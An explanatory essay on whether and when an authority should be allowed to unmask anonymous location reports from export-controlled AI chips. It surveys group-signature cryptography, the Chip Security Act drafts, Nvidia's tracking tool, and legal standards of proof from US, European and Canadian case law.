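# Evidence thresholds and due process before unmasking an AI accelerator

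## Anonymous reports from AI chips and what unmasking reveals

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train or run AI models in a data centre. The United States restricts where companies may export the most capable ones, and smugglers have a reason to evade those restrictions, so researchers and legislators have asked whether a chip could itself supply evidence of where it is. The usual proposal is a *report* (technically, an attestation), which is a signed statement from the chip about its location, configuration or activity.

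An ordinary report identifies the chip that signed it. An *anonymous report* proves only that it comes from a genuine registered chip, without showing which one. Designers can include a secret key that lets an authority later find out which chip signed a given anonymous report. Using that key is called *unmasking*, or "opening" in cryptography. Unmasking puts the *operator* at risk. The operator is the company or body that runs the chip, which may be neither its buyer nor the customer renting it.

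There is no known deployed scheme for anonymous reports from AI chips, and no known legal procedure written for one. The cryptography needed is decades old. Tracking of chips by name already exists, and bills before the US Congress would extend it. Rules for unmasking would have to be drawn by analogy from export-control practice, the law of searches and disclosure, and arms-control treaties.

### How a chip signs a report

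A digital signature uses two linked numbers: a private key that stays inside the chip and a public key that anyone may have. The authority collecting reports first sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The chip combines this number with the facts it must report, such as its firmware version or its reply time to a landmark server (a server at a known location that times the chip's reply to calculate the chip's maximum distance). It then uses its private key to compute a signature over the whole report. The authority checks the signature against the public key, which the manufacturer recorded when it made the chip. If anyone has altered a single character of the report, the check fails.

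*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee processor", which can see the data and instructions going in and out and sign claims about them. If someone tries to break in, a detection system wipes the private key so that the chip can no longer sign anything. Several chips can also combine their claims into a single statement, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount.

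Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some variant is feasible but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against physical attack by well-resourced actors, possibly including states, as an open problem. So a valid signature proves that somebody used a particular private key, but the truth of the signed statement depends on how well the hardware around the key has resisted attack.

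### Hiding the signer and finding it again

Pooled claims hide the figures. Hiding the signer takes a different tool, the group signature, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. Every member of a group has its own private key, but one public key checks the signatures of all of them. Applied to AI chips, the textbook construction would run like this:

1. **Setup.** An issuer, perhaps the manufacturer, publishes the group's public key. An opening authority creates a separate pair of encryption keys. The public half goes into every chip; the private half is the opening key.
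2. **Joining.** Chip *i* generates a secret *x* and receives from the issuer a certificate that ties the secret to the chip's identity. The issuer enters the chip in a register.
3. **Signing.** To send a statement *m*, the chip encrypts its own identity under the opening authority's public key, with fresh randomness each time, which gives a ciphertext *E*. It then computes a zero-knowledge proof *π*, meaning a proof that shows a statement to be true and gives away nothing else. The statement is that the signer knows a secret with a valid certificate, and that *E* contains the identity in that same certificate. The anonymous report is the triple (*m*, *E*, *π*), with *π* tied to *m* so that nobody can move it to another statement.
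4. **Checking.** Anyone can check *π* with the group's public key. A chip that encrypted a false identity, or none, could not have produced a valid proof.
5. **Opening.** The holder of the opening key decrypts *E*, reads the identity and looks it up in the register.

The better schemes add a proof that the decryption was correct. Without one, a reviewer has to trust the authority's result, and a corrupt authority could attribute a report to a chip that didn't send it.

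Only the holder of the opening key can tell whether two reports came from the same chip. Operators will like that, but it means the authority cannot tell whether a thousand anonymous reports came from a thousand chips or one. Designers can fix this by adding a tag that repeats whenever the same chip reports twice in one period. The authority can then count chips without identifying them, but reports that share a tag become linkable.

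The key that opens one report can open every report signed by any chip in the group, whether or not the report is suspicious. Splitting the key among several holders makes misuse harder, but enough of them acting together can still open any report. Anonymity doesn't require such a key. Direct anonymous attestation, which is closely related to group signatures and which the security chips in ordinary personal computers can use, has no opening authority. The power to unmask is therefore a design choice, and it has a particular drawback in this field. Petrie and colleagues want hardware to stand in for a trusted third party because they think it extremely difficult to find one that all major powers would accept, but an opening key again requires a trusted party to hold it.

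### What unmasking yields

Decryption reveals only a chip's identity in a register. To find a company's name, the manufacturer uses its records to match that identity to a serial number, the serial number to a shipment, and the shipment to a buyer. The first buyer is often a firm that builds servers and resells them, so the investigator may need records from a second company and then a third.

Bloomberg recently reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on Lowyat.NET, the manufacturer Gigabyte then confirmed that the servers had first gone to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. If one of those chips had sent an anonymous report and an authority had unmasked it, the sales records would have led to Malaysia. That would have been a useful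 lead for investigating a diverted chip (one moved to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow), but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the Malaysian customer was running the chip in Shanghai.

Unmasking therefore doesn't reveal who held the chip on the day it signed the report. It also doesn't reveal who was renting the chip or what it was computing, unless the report included that information, in which case anyone who received the report could already read it. The authority already knew that some genuine chip was near a certain landmark server, and unmasking tells it which chip that was and gives it a buyer to question. However, if an attacker has extracted a chip's private key, he can sign reports elsewhere in that chip's name, and unmasking them leads to a buyer who wasn't involved.

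Unmasking also reveals more than the requester asked for. Data centres buy chips by the thousand, and a single serial number can lead to a purchase order covering a whole building, so a request about one report may expose an operator's entire stock.

### Network addresses and silent chips

An operator can lose its anonymity even if no one uses the opening key. Each report carries a source internet address, and public registries list which organisations hold which blocks of addresses. Whoever runs the receiving server may therefore be able to identify the operator, even if the report's cryptography is perfect. Sending the report through a relay hides the address but adds delay. Where the report depends on signal timing, that delay makes the location estimate less precise, because the chip can seem farther from the landmark server than it is.

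A report can also reveal its sender when there are few possible operators. If one company runs every registered chip in a country, a report showing that a genuine chip is there identifies the company. An operator's anonymity depends on how many other operators could have sent the report, and there may be very few even when the group contains a million chips. Any rule on unmasking would need to cover address logs and location data as well. Otherwise, an authority without the evidence to request unmasking could get the name from its own server records.

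Unmasking can't identify a chip that never reports, because there is no signature to open. A smuggler's easiest countermeasure is therefore to keep the chip off the network. Suppose that 100,000 registered chips should each report once a month, and the tags show reports from 99,200. If the reports are anonymous, the authority knows that 800 chips are missing but not which ones. Named reports would give it the 800 serial numbers, and it could start calling buyers.

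A designer can penalize a chip's failure to report. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip from operating unless it installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and the same mechanism could enforce a reporting requirement. That comes close to the remote off-switch that chipmakers object to most. Nvidia declared in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

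### What an operator loses

Unmasking a chip first exposes its site, because a location report joined to a company's name reveals roughly where that company keeps very expensive hardware. For a military or intelligence user, the site's existence may itself be secret. Repeated unmasking also reveals when a facility opened, when the chips left it, and where they went.

Opening reports in bulk, or tracing one report to its purchase order, also reveals how many chips an operator has, and a rival can use that number to estimate what models the operator can train. O'Gara and colleagues write that frontier systems are typically trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, so a count approaching that shows that the operator aims to train one.

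Information of this kind does not always stay with the agency that gathered it. On 19 November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released export-licensing records. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the records showed the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped as of May. The licence files held the same two facts as chip reports, a name and a quantity, and became public in a dispute between Congress and the administration over export policy. An operator weighing the risk of being unmasked has to consider everyone who might later obtain the file.

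Operators that rent out chips also have customers to protect. Naming a cloud provider often leads to a demand for its client list, especially since Commerce issued an interim rule in November 2026 aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. A client that wanted to keep its model confidential may then have to explain the project to a foreign government.

The stakes are higher still between states. Petrie and colleagues argue that checking a rival's AI development by current methods would require so much transparency that it could compromise national security and speed up the transfer of technology between competitors. O'Gara and colleagues also worry about trade secrets, and about governments that might use chip mechanisms to widen surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. They conclude that there will need to be limits on who may obtain the information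 and what they may do with it. None of these losses is easy to reverse. Even if a manufacturer issues a chip with a new key, a rival that has learned where the building is will still know its location.

### Today's records carry names

Practice is moving towards identification. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the company as saying that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.

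An anonymous report would keep identity and location apart. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that the bureau uses the records in its audits. Accounts differ on who verifies the products. Nvidia's wording is that customers verify their own, whereas TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia does so during inspections. The difference matters considerably to operators because it determines whether the supplier holds an up-to-date map of its customers' data centres. TechRadar also notes that Nvidia has not disclosed an enforcement procedure or a penalty for customers who fail to comply.

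Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* says it is officially for monitoring the health of large numbers of chips but can also give their approximate location. A headline on Nvidia's blog called the company's data-centre fleet software "Opt-In". That was probably the same product, in which case it is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds. Coverage is still modest, at more than 100,000 data-centre chips by Nvidia's count, about what a single frontier developer might use for training. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still where they should be, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

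All of this depends on a supplier's terms of business. The announcement includes no threshold of suspicion and no appeal, so an operator that objects to a disclosure would have to look for protection in its contract or its own country's law.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may write location checks into law. Several versions of the Chip Security Act differ on what must happen before a company has to notify the government about a chip, which bears directly on unmasking.

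The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, would require anyone holding an export licence for covered chips to notify BIS promptly on obtaining "credible information" that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, instead requires Commerce to write a rule that includes a duty to notify BIS whenever the security mechanisms "fail to confirm" that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, with reasonable time allowed for checking or repairing the mechanism. Representative Bill Huizenga then offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives'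 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, keeps the failure-to-confirm trigger but provides that the rule "may include" the duty, so Commerce could leave it out.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 | Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for notifying BIS | Credible information of a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | Mechanism fails to confirm that the chip was not diverted | Mechanism fails to confirm that the chip was not diverted |
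| Is the duty certain? | Yes | Yes | No, Commerce decides |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Government record of each chip's location and end user | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The earlier trigger was credible information, such as a tip, a photograph, or a serial number on a server in the wrong city. The later trigger is a chip's failure to confirm its location, which a dead network link can cause as easily as smuggling can. The later wording would catch more diverted chips, but many more that had not been diverted. It is also poorly suited to anonymous reporting, because a company can only notify BIS that a *particular* chip has failed to confirm its location if it can identify that chip.

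Public descriptions tend to be unclear about this. A committee press release from the time of the March vote, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, still referred to companies sharing credible information. A Reuters explainer in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, describes chipmakers notifying the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users.

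The 2025 bill would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current end user, and compel licence holders to supply the information. The June amendment would let Commerce also compel everyone who helps to design, make, sell or ship a chip that goes abroad, and those who oversee it or keep it physically secure, which would seem to include the firm guarding the data centre.

Commerce could not use the amendment to require a kill switch or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, and none of the amendment's requirements would apply to chips inside the United States. Commerce would have to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks in later, enhanced mechanisms. A company might satisfy the rules without any chip reports, because periodic on-site audits count as a security mechanism, as do timed signals to a landmark server. But the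 amendment sets no standard of suspicion that Commerce must meet before it looks up a chip in the record, and it keeps the existing limits on court review of export-control decisions.

None of this was law at the start of December 2026. By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but the administration had not endorsed it. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were circulating revised wording. Two days later, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*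 (2026), the head of an advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending measures would pass. This is a campaigner's guess about the measures as a group, not about which trigger, if any, would become law.

### The argument over names

Officials who want named records begin with the smuggling cases. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, alleged at the time of the March vote that China was trying to get round the controls, and his committee pointed to federal charges against three people over chips worth billions of dollars. Such chips often leave the United States legally and are diverted later in a third country, where a licence file is little help. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose more about the companies that buy its chips. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal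 expertise, would make the government record compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

This case is strong because a named register shows which chips have stopped responding. No refinement of group signatures can give an investigator that list without removing the anonymity of the chips on it.

Anonymous reports would answer opponents' fear of surveillance better than their other complaints. Nvidia objected in 2025 that hidden access of any kind gives hackers a way in. This objection applies only partly to an opening key, which decrypts a label on a report and cannot switch a chip off or read its memory. Still, a thief who copied the key could unmask every report he had collected, and the operators might never find out.

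Tracking requirements could also hurt chipmakers financially. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July press item on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks, noted significant opposition in the technology industry to this bill and two related ones, and Reuters expects new compliance costs for Nvidia. Foreign buyers who dislike being tracked may also turn to other suppliers. Huizenga's amendment addresses that concern by letting Commerce waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burden American competitiveness and enough untracked foreign chips are on the market. Supporters reply that tracking could increase sales. The 2025 bill anticipates larger and quicker shipments to more countries once chips can show where they are. O'Gara and colleagues think reliable location reports might at least spare third countries from new controls, though they concede that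 governments would need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing ones.

If Commerce builds the full record, it will have little need to unmask exported chips, because it will already know their identities, locations and users. Conditional anonymity would then matter mainly for chips outside that record: those inside the United States, those that other countries make, and those that rival governments would never agree to list with Washington.

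## How strong the evidence must be

No law sets a *standard of proof* for unmasking a chip, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a reviewer (the independent person or panel that decides the request) may grant it. Whoever writes the rule will have to borrow a standard from another field or calculate one from the harm that wrong decisions would cause. American law alone offers five possible standards, which differ greatly in how much a requester (the agency, company or state that wants the name) would have to show.

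Suppose an anonymous report contains a restricted chip's reply to a landmark server in Hong Kong, and the reply arrived fast enough to place the chip within 300 kilometres. Smugglers may have diverted the chip, but it could also be there under an export licence, the server's timing could be faulty, or a thief could have extracted the private key from a chip that has never left Malaysia.

### Five standards, from weakest to strongest

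Relevance is the weakest of the five. It governs administrative subpoenas, which are demands for information that an agency issues without asking a judge first. The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1950. A court decree already required several salt producers to stop certain trade practices, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered them to report again on their compliance, though it had no evidence that they were violating the decree. The producers called this a fishing expedition, meaning a search for wrongdoing without prior grounds for suspicion. The Court upheld the order even on the assumption that they were right. It held that an agency may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or simply to assure itself that nobody is violating it. The demand only has to fall within the agency's authority, be reasonably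 definite and seek relevant information.

If the recipient refuses, the agency must go to court, but the judge checks little beyond those conditions. According to Mass Legal Services' *U.S. V. Comley*, a summary of a later case, sworn statements from government officials can be enough to satisfy them. For the Hong Kong report, an official would swear that the Commerce Department administers export controls and that the chip's identity would help it check compliance. The official could swear the same about a chip that is where its licence says it should be. The relevance requirement would stop an official from seeking a company's name for an unrelated purpose, but it doesn't separate suspicious reports from ordinary ones.

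In another passage of *Morton Salt*, less favorable to agencies, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that if the Commission had asked a court to order the extra reports, that court could properly have required some evidence of a probable violation. By analogy, the standard for unmasking may depend on who holds the opening key. An agency that holds the key itself could argue that it only has to show relevance, while one that needs a judge's order to use the key might have to bring evidence of a probable violation.

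The next standard up appears in section 2703 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, which covers government demands to telephone and internet companies. Under subsection (d), a court may order a company to hand over customer records if the government offers "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. Before Congress tightened the wording in 1994, the government needed only a reason to believe that the records were relevant to a legitimate inquiry. *Section 2703(d) Court Orders*, a conference slide, places the standard for these orders below probable cause but notes that, unlike a subpoena, an order requires a judge to examine the facts.

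Under this test, investigators making a chip request would have to give the time of the report, the landmark server's position, the reply time and the open case that the name would advance. They wouldn't have to show that the operator had done anything wrong. For example, if they were pursuing a smuggler who supplied data centres around Hong Kong, the identity of a lawful chip in the next building might also be material. The section applies only to criminal investigations, so a routine export audit or a treaty inspection would need a different basis.

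The reasonable suspicion standard has almost the same wording but a different purpose. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a police officer may stop and frisk a person if specific and articulable facts, together with reasonable inferences from them, justify it. The facts must point to the person stopped, whereas under section 2703(d) they need only connect the records to an inquiry. Under reasonable suspicion, the requester in the Hong Kong case would have to explain why this particular chip may well violate a rule. It might show, for example, that Commerce has licensed very few chips of that model for the area. Neither a hunch nor the area's reputation for smuggling would be enough.

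The police need probable cause to get a search warrant. *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) defines it as a "fair probability" that a search will find contraband or evidence of a crime in a particular place. Courts have said that this can be less than an even chance. A requester held to this standard would have to check for innocent explanations by searching the licence files, testing the server's timing and, if possible, getting a reading from a second server.

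The strongest of the five is "more likely than not", which lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. American civil courts use it to decide who wins, and Commerce must meet it when seeking a civil penalty for an export violation. It is poorly suited to unmasking because the requester would need as much evidence to begin its investigation as to win the case. The standard also works best when both sides have spoken, and an unidentified operator has had no chance to answer. Higher standards, such as proof beyond a reasonable doubt, have the same drawbacks to a greater degree.

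### Naming the person behind an internet address

Police investigating online crime often have a record of what someone did and the internet address they used, but only the internet provider knows which customer was using that address at the time. An authority with an anonymous report is in much the same position, since it knows the location and the activity but not the name.

The U.S. Code lets an agency use an administrative subpoena to get a customer's name, street address, payment details and any temporarily assigned network address from a provider without notifying the customer. Federal appeals courts have generally found this constitutional because customers have already given the information to their provider. A drafter who followed this precedent, the nearest in domestic law, would require only that the information be relevant.

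Courts elsewhere have been stricter. In 2006 Swiss police gave their Slovenian colleagues an internet address that someone had used on a file-sharing network to exchange child sexual abuse material. The Slovenian police asked the provider for the customer's name without a court order. The customer was the suspect's father. In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated the son's right to private life, because the law the police relied on was unclear and offered almost no protection against arbitrary use, and Slovenia's own constitution required a court order.

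Vehabović (2018) dissented in *Case of Benedik v. Slovenia*, arguing that the provider had disclosed only a name and a postal address, and that these were the details of the suspect's father, not the suspect. The majority replied that the name could not be separated from the activity the police already knew about, because they had sought the name to link it to that activity. The majority's reasoning fits AI chips better, because an operator's name does harm mainly when someone links it to a location report. Vehabović's point about the father is still a reason for caution about reliability, since a chip's first buyer may be no more involved than the father was.

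*Benedik* deals more with who should approve a request than with how strong the evidence must be. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Bykovets* (2024) briefly addresses both. Calgary police were investigating fraudulent online purchases from a liquor store and asked the store's payment processor for the internet addresses involved, which it handed over voluntarily. The court held, by five votes to four, that the request was a search because an internet address, though it contains no name, is a first step that can lead to one. The majority thought police could get a judge's approval with little trouble. As an example, they cited an existing order for transmission data that is available on reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. The dissenters considered only what the addresses revealed by themselves, which was the name of an internet provider, and saw nothing private in that.

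Germany has gone furthest towards defining a minimum. In *Legal provisions on providing and obtaining information on subscriber data are unconstitutional* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court struck down laws that let police and intelligence agencies obtain customer details whenever they needed them for their work. The court accepted that a customer's name is not very sensitive but still ruled out "purely speculative" requests. A request made for a criminal investigation requires at least an initial suspicion, based on facts, that someone has committed an offence. A request made to prevent harm usually requires a specific danger in the individual case, though a less definite danger can be enough if the interest at stake is important.

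The Federal Constitutional Court compared the procedure to a double door. One law must allow the telephone company to release the data, a separate law must allow the agency to collect it, and each must contain its own limits. A chip scheme could use the same structure, with one rule governing when the key holder may decrypt an identity and a second governing when an investigator may receive it or match it to the manufacturer's sales records. An investigator who misread his own powers would then still have to satisfy the key holder's rule.

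The most permissive of the European rulings is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024). It concerned Hadopi, a French agency set up to act against online copyright infringement. Organisations representing copyright owners collected the internet addresses of people sharing files, and the agency obtained their names from internet providers so that it could act against them. The judges sat as a full court, which, according to EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), happens only in rare cases such as those of exceptional importance. They allowed the agency to get the names without asking a court each time, but on these conditions:

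- Providers must keep names, addresses and traffic data so strictly apart that nobody can combine them into a profile.
- The agency may use an address only to identify a person suspected of an offence, and may not track what else he does online.
- If the same person is caught again, a court or independent body must approve before officials link his name to the titles of the files, and this review can't be fully automatic.
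- An independent body must regularly check the system for abuse and for how reliably it detects offences.

eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes the judgment as a partial departure from the court's strict approach to data retention. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), by the campaign group that brought the case and lost, goes further and says that it ends online anonymity in practice.

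A chip authority relying on this ruling would struggle to meet the first condition. Under the ruling, a name is harmless as long as it is kept apart from the revealing data, but the authority would already have that data, the location report, when it asked for the name. To imitate the French scheme, a legislature would have to give the reports to one body and the register of identities to another. The last condition, the reliability check, would be easier to apply to chips. A location system that often wrongly placed chips near Hong Kong would fail it, and its reports could not support a light standard.

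### Anonymous speakers and unknown importers

Private parties also go to court to unmask people, usually because they can't sue someone without knowing who it is. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), the software company Dendrite wanted to identify a person who had criticised it on a Yahoo! message board. The New Jersey appeals court required the company to try to notify the writer, quote the exact statements, state a valid legal claim and produce evidence for every element of it. Even then, the judge had to weigh the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right to speak anonymously. Dendrite lost because it couldn't show that the posts had harmed it.

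In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a Delaware town councilman wanted to identify an online critic. The state's Supreme Court simplified the test by dropping the separate weighing exercise and requiring enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, meaning enough for a reasonable jury to find in the plaintiff's favour. But it excused plaintiffs from proving what they couldn't know without the name, such as whether the writer had knowingly lied. The same allowance would make sense for chips. Before unmasking, a requester can show that a chip is a restricted model, that it is in a restricted place and that no licence covers it. The requester can't be expected to show that the operator knew the chip was smuggled until the operator has been identified and can be questioned.

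These two cases are otherwise a weak basis for protecting chip operators. The American courts set a high bar because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, but a report that the government requires a chip to send is hardly the operator's speech.

An English case from 1973 is closer on its facts. Norwich Pharmacal owned the patent on a chemical used in animal feed, and official trade statistics showed that other firms were importing it without permission. Customs knew who the importers were but refused to name them. In *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise*, the House of Lords ordered it to disclose the names, holding that anyone who gets mixed up in another's wrongdoing, however innocently, has a duty to help the victim identify the wrongdoer. Later courts have required an arguable case that someone committed a wrong, a real need for the name, and a disclosure proportionate to that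 need.

A chip manufacturer or reseller would be in the position of Customs, since it handled the goods lawfully and has the names. An "arguable case" is a low standard. That did not matter much in *Norwich Pharmacal*, because the statistics left little doubt that somebody had infringed the patent, but an anomalous chip report leaves open whether there was any violation. The English test is therefore a better model for cases where investigators already have a smuggled chip or a shipping document and need to know who was behind it.

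### Companies, foreign operators and licences

Most of the internet cases concern people at home, but most operators of AI chips are companies. Under *Morton Salt*, companies "can claim no equality with individuals in the enjoyment of a right to privacy." They also have no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves. Canada's judges protect a "biographical core" of personal information, such as a person's health or sexual preferences, and a data centre has no close equivalent. Germany's constitutional court remarked in 2012 that looking up who held permanent internet addresses mattered little as long as the holders were mainly institutions and large users.

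Even with this weaker protection, the U.S. Supreme Court left room for companies to resist a demand that is too broad or unrelated to the investigation, provided that they first ask the agency to narrow it. An operator's losses are mostly commercial or strategic, and a legislature can protect against them whether or not a constitution does.

Many operators are also abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), American agents working with Mexican police searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without an American warrant. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not apply to the search of a nonresident foreigner's property in another country. In a 2020 case about foreign charities, the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Malaysian cloud company could therefore expect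 little help from the Constitution. The company could argue that the search takes place in the United States, where an official decrypts the identity, but no court has ruled on that argument.

Congress can give foreigners more protection than the Constitution does. When the government demands the contents of a foreign customer's messages, federal law lets the provider object that disclosure would break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. The judge then considers, among other things, the customer's ties to the United States, the importance of the information and whether the government could get it in a less harmful way. The provision doesn't cover customers' names, but Congress could include a similar provision that covers them in a chip statute.

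Export licensing gives the strongest argument for a low standard. American courts let inspectors enter some closely regulated businesses without a warrant, and *United States v. Biswell* (1972) applied this to a licensed gun dealer, who had chosen a trade he knew was subject to inspection. Advanced chips are controlled goods too. Commerce can make disclosure a condition of the export licence, and a buyer who dislikes the condition needn't buy. *Morton Salt* supports the general idea, since the court there noted that favours from government often bring closer regulation.

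But this exception is narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the city's claim that it could inspect hotel registers on demand. The Court recognised only four industries as closely regulated (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards) and held that hotel owners must have a chance to challenge a demand before a neutral decision-maker. Even in those four industries, an earlier case about junkyards requires the law to limit inspections in a regular and predictable way. A licence also binds only those who accepted its terms, and a company that buys second-hand servers from a reseller or rents chips by the hour may never have seen them.

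A buyer's consent also means less when there is little choice of supplier. And if the government promises anonymous reporting to make the condition acceptable, it can't reasonably use the same condition to unmask chips whenever it likes. The terms would have to state the standard for unmasking in advance, and nothing in the current bills does that. The U.S. Senate text would let Commerce verify an exported chip's ownership and location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the draft as forbidding features that disable a chip "without due process". Those words are not in the bill as Senator Cotton introduced it, and they concern disabling chips, not unmasking them.

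The Constitution therefore probably permits an American authority to unmask a foreign company's chip on relevance alone. Whether the authority should do so is a policy question that depends on how the harm of naming an innocent operator compares with the benefit of catching a guilty one.

### Calculating a threshold

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence about a particular report, that the chip is diverted or breaking a rule. Let *B* be the benefit of unmasking it if it is, and *C* the harm of unmasking it if it isn't, both measured against leaving the report sealed. Unmasking produces *B* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it does more good than harm on average when

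*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a rightful unmasking does four times as much good as a wrongful one does harm (*B* = 4 and *C* = 1), the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. At that threshold, 100 unmaskings would expose 20 violators, for 80 units of good, and 80 innocent operators, for 80 units of harm. A legislator who thinks 80 innocent operators is too many implicitly judges *C* to be more than a quarter of *B*.

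Judges seldom attach numbers to their standards, and the Supreme Court has said that probable cause can't be reduced to percentages. C. M. A. McCauliff asked federal judges for numbers anyway, in a survey published in 1982. The table gives rough averages of their answers and the value of *B* that would make each one the right threshold under the formula.

| Standard | Judges' average, roughly | Benefit that would justify it |
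|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 2.3 times the harm |
| Probable cause | 45% | 1.2 times the harm |
| More likely than not | 55% | 0.8 times the harm |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 0.1 times the harm |

Relevance and the section 2703(d) test are missing because they measure how a record relates to an inquiry, not how likely it is that somebody broke the law. The averages also hide wide disagreement among the judges. In 2016 Richard Seltzer, Russell Canan and colleagues published their own survey on the question. Its title asks whether the search for numbers is a search for "fool's gold". That seems too pessimistic for the present purpose. The numbers are much too rough to decide a close case, but they show that a threshold of 20% is lower than what most judges seem to mean by reasonable suspicion, and far below probable cause.

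Setting the standard too high does harm. Suppose that *B* is four times *C*, but the law requires probable cause. A hundred reports, each with a 30% chance of a violation, would then stay sealed. Opening them would have found 30 violators, a benefit of 120 units, and done 70 units of harm to innocent operators, so the stricter rule loses a net 50 units.

The figure of four is only an illustration, and the true ratio is probably lower. *B* counts only what unmasking adds, which is little if investigators could find the chip another way or if the sales records lead to a reseller that has gone out of business. If only half of rightful unmaskings help the investigation, *B* falls from 4 to 2 and the threshold rises to 33%.

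Unmasking causes some harm even when the suspicion is correct, because the purchase order behind a diverted chip may expose lawful chips and uninvolved customers. If every unmasking causes a fixed harm *K*, the condition becomes *p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*B* + *C*). With *K* = 0.5 and the original values of *B* and *C*, the threshold is 30%, about the level of reasonable suspicion.

*C* also includes harm to people other than the operator. CSIS recalls the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American plan to give the government access to the encryption keys in consumer devices. Foreign competitors advertised their products as free of it, and American companies lost business. Competitors could use an opening key in the same way. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Every wrongful unmasking that became public would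 make such claims more believable and harm the whole industry.

Safeguards, by contrast, lower the threshold. If the investigator must keep the name secret, destroy it when the suspicion proves wrong and compensate the operator, *C* might fall by half. With *B* still at 4, the threshold would then be 11%. Operators can therefore bargain for better protection when an authority wants a lower standard.

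More careful estimates won't fix one weakness of the formula. The requester receives most of *B* and suffers almost none of *C*, so it has a strong incentive to exaggerate *B* relative to *C*. An official could lower the threshold to 1% by claiming that one smuggled chip does 99 times as much harm as one wrongful unmasking. The legislature should set the ratio in advance, and the reviewer should not reconsider it in each case.

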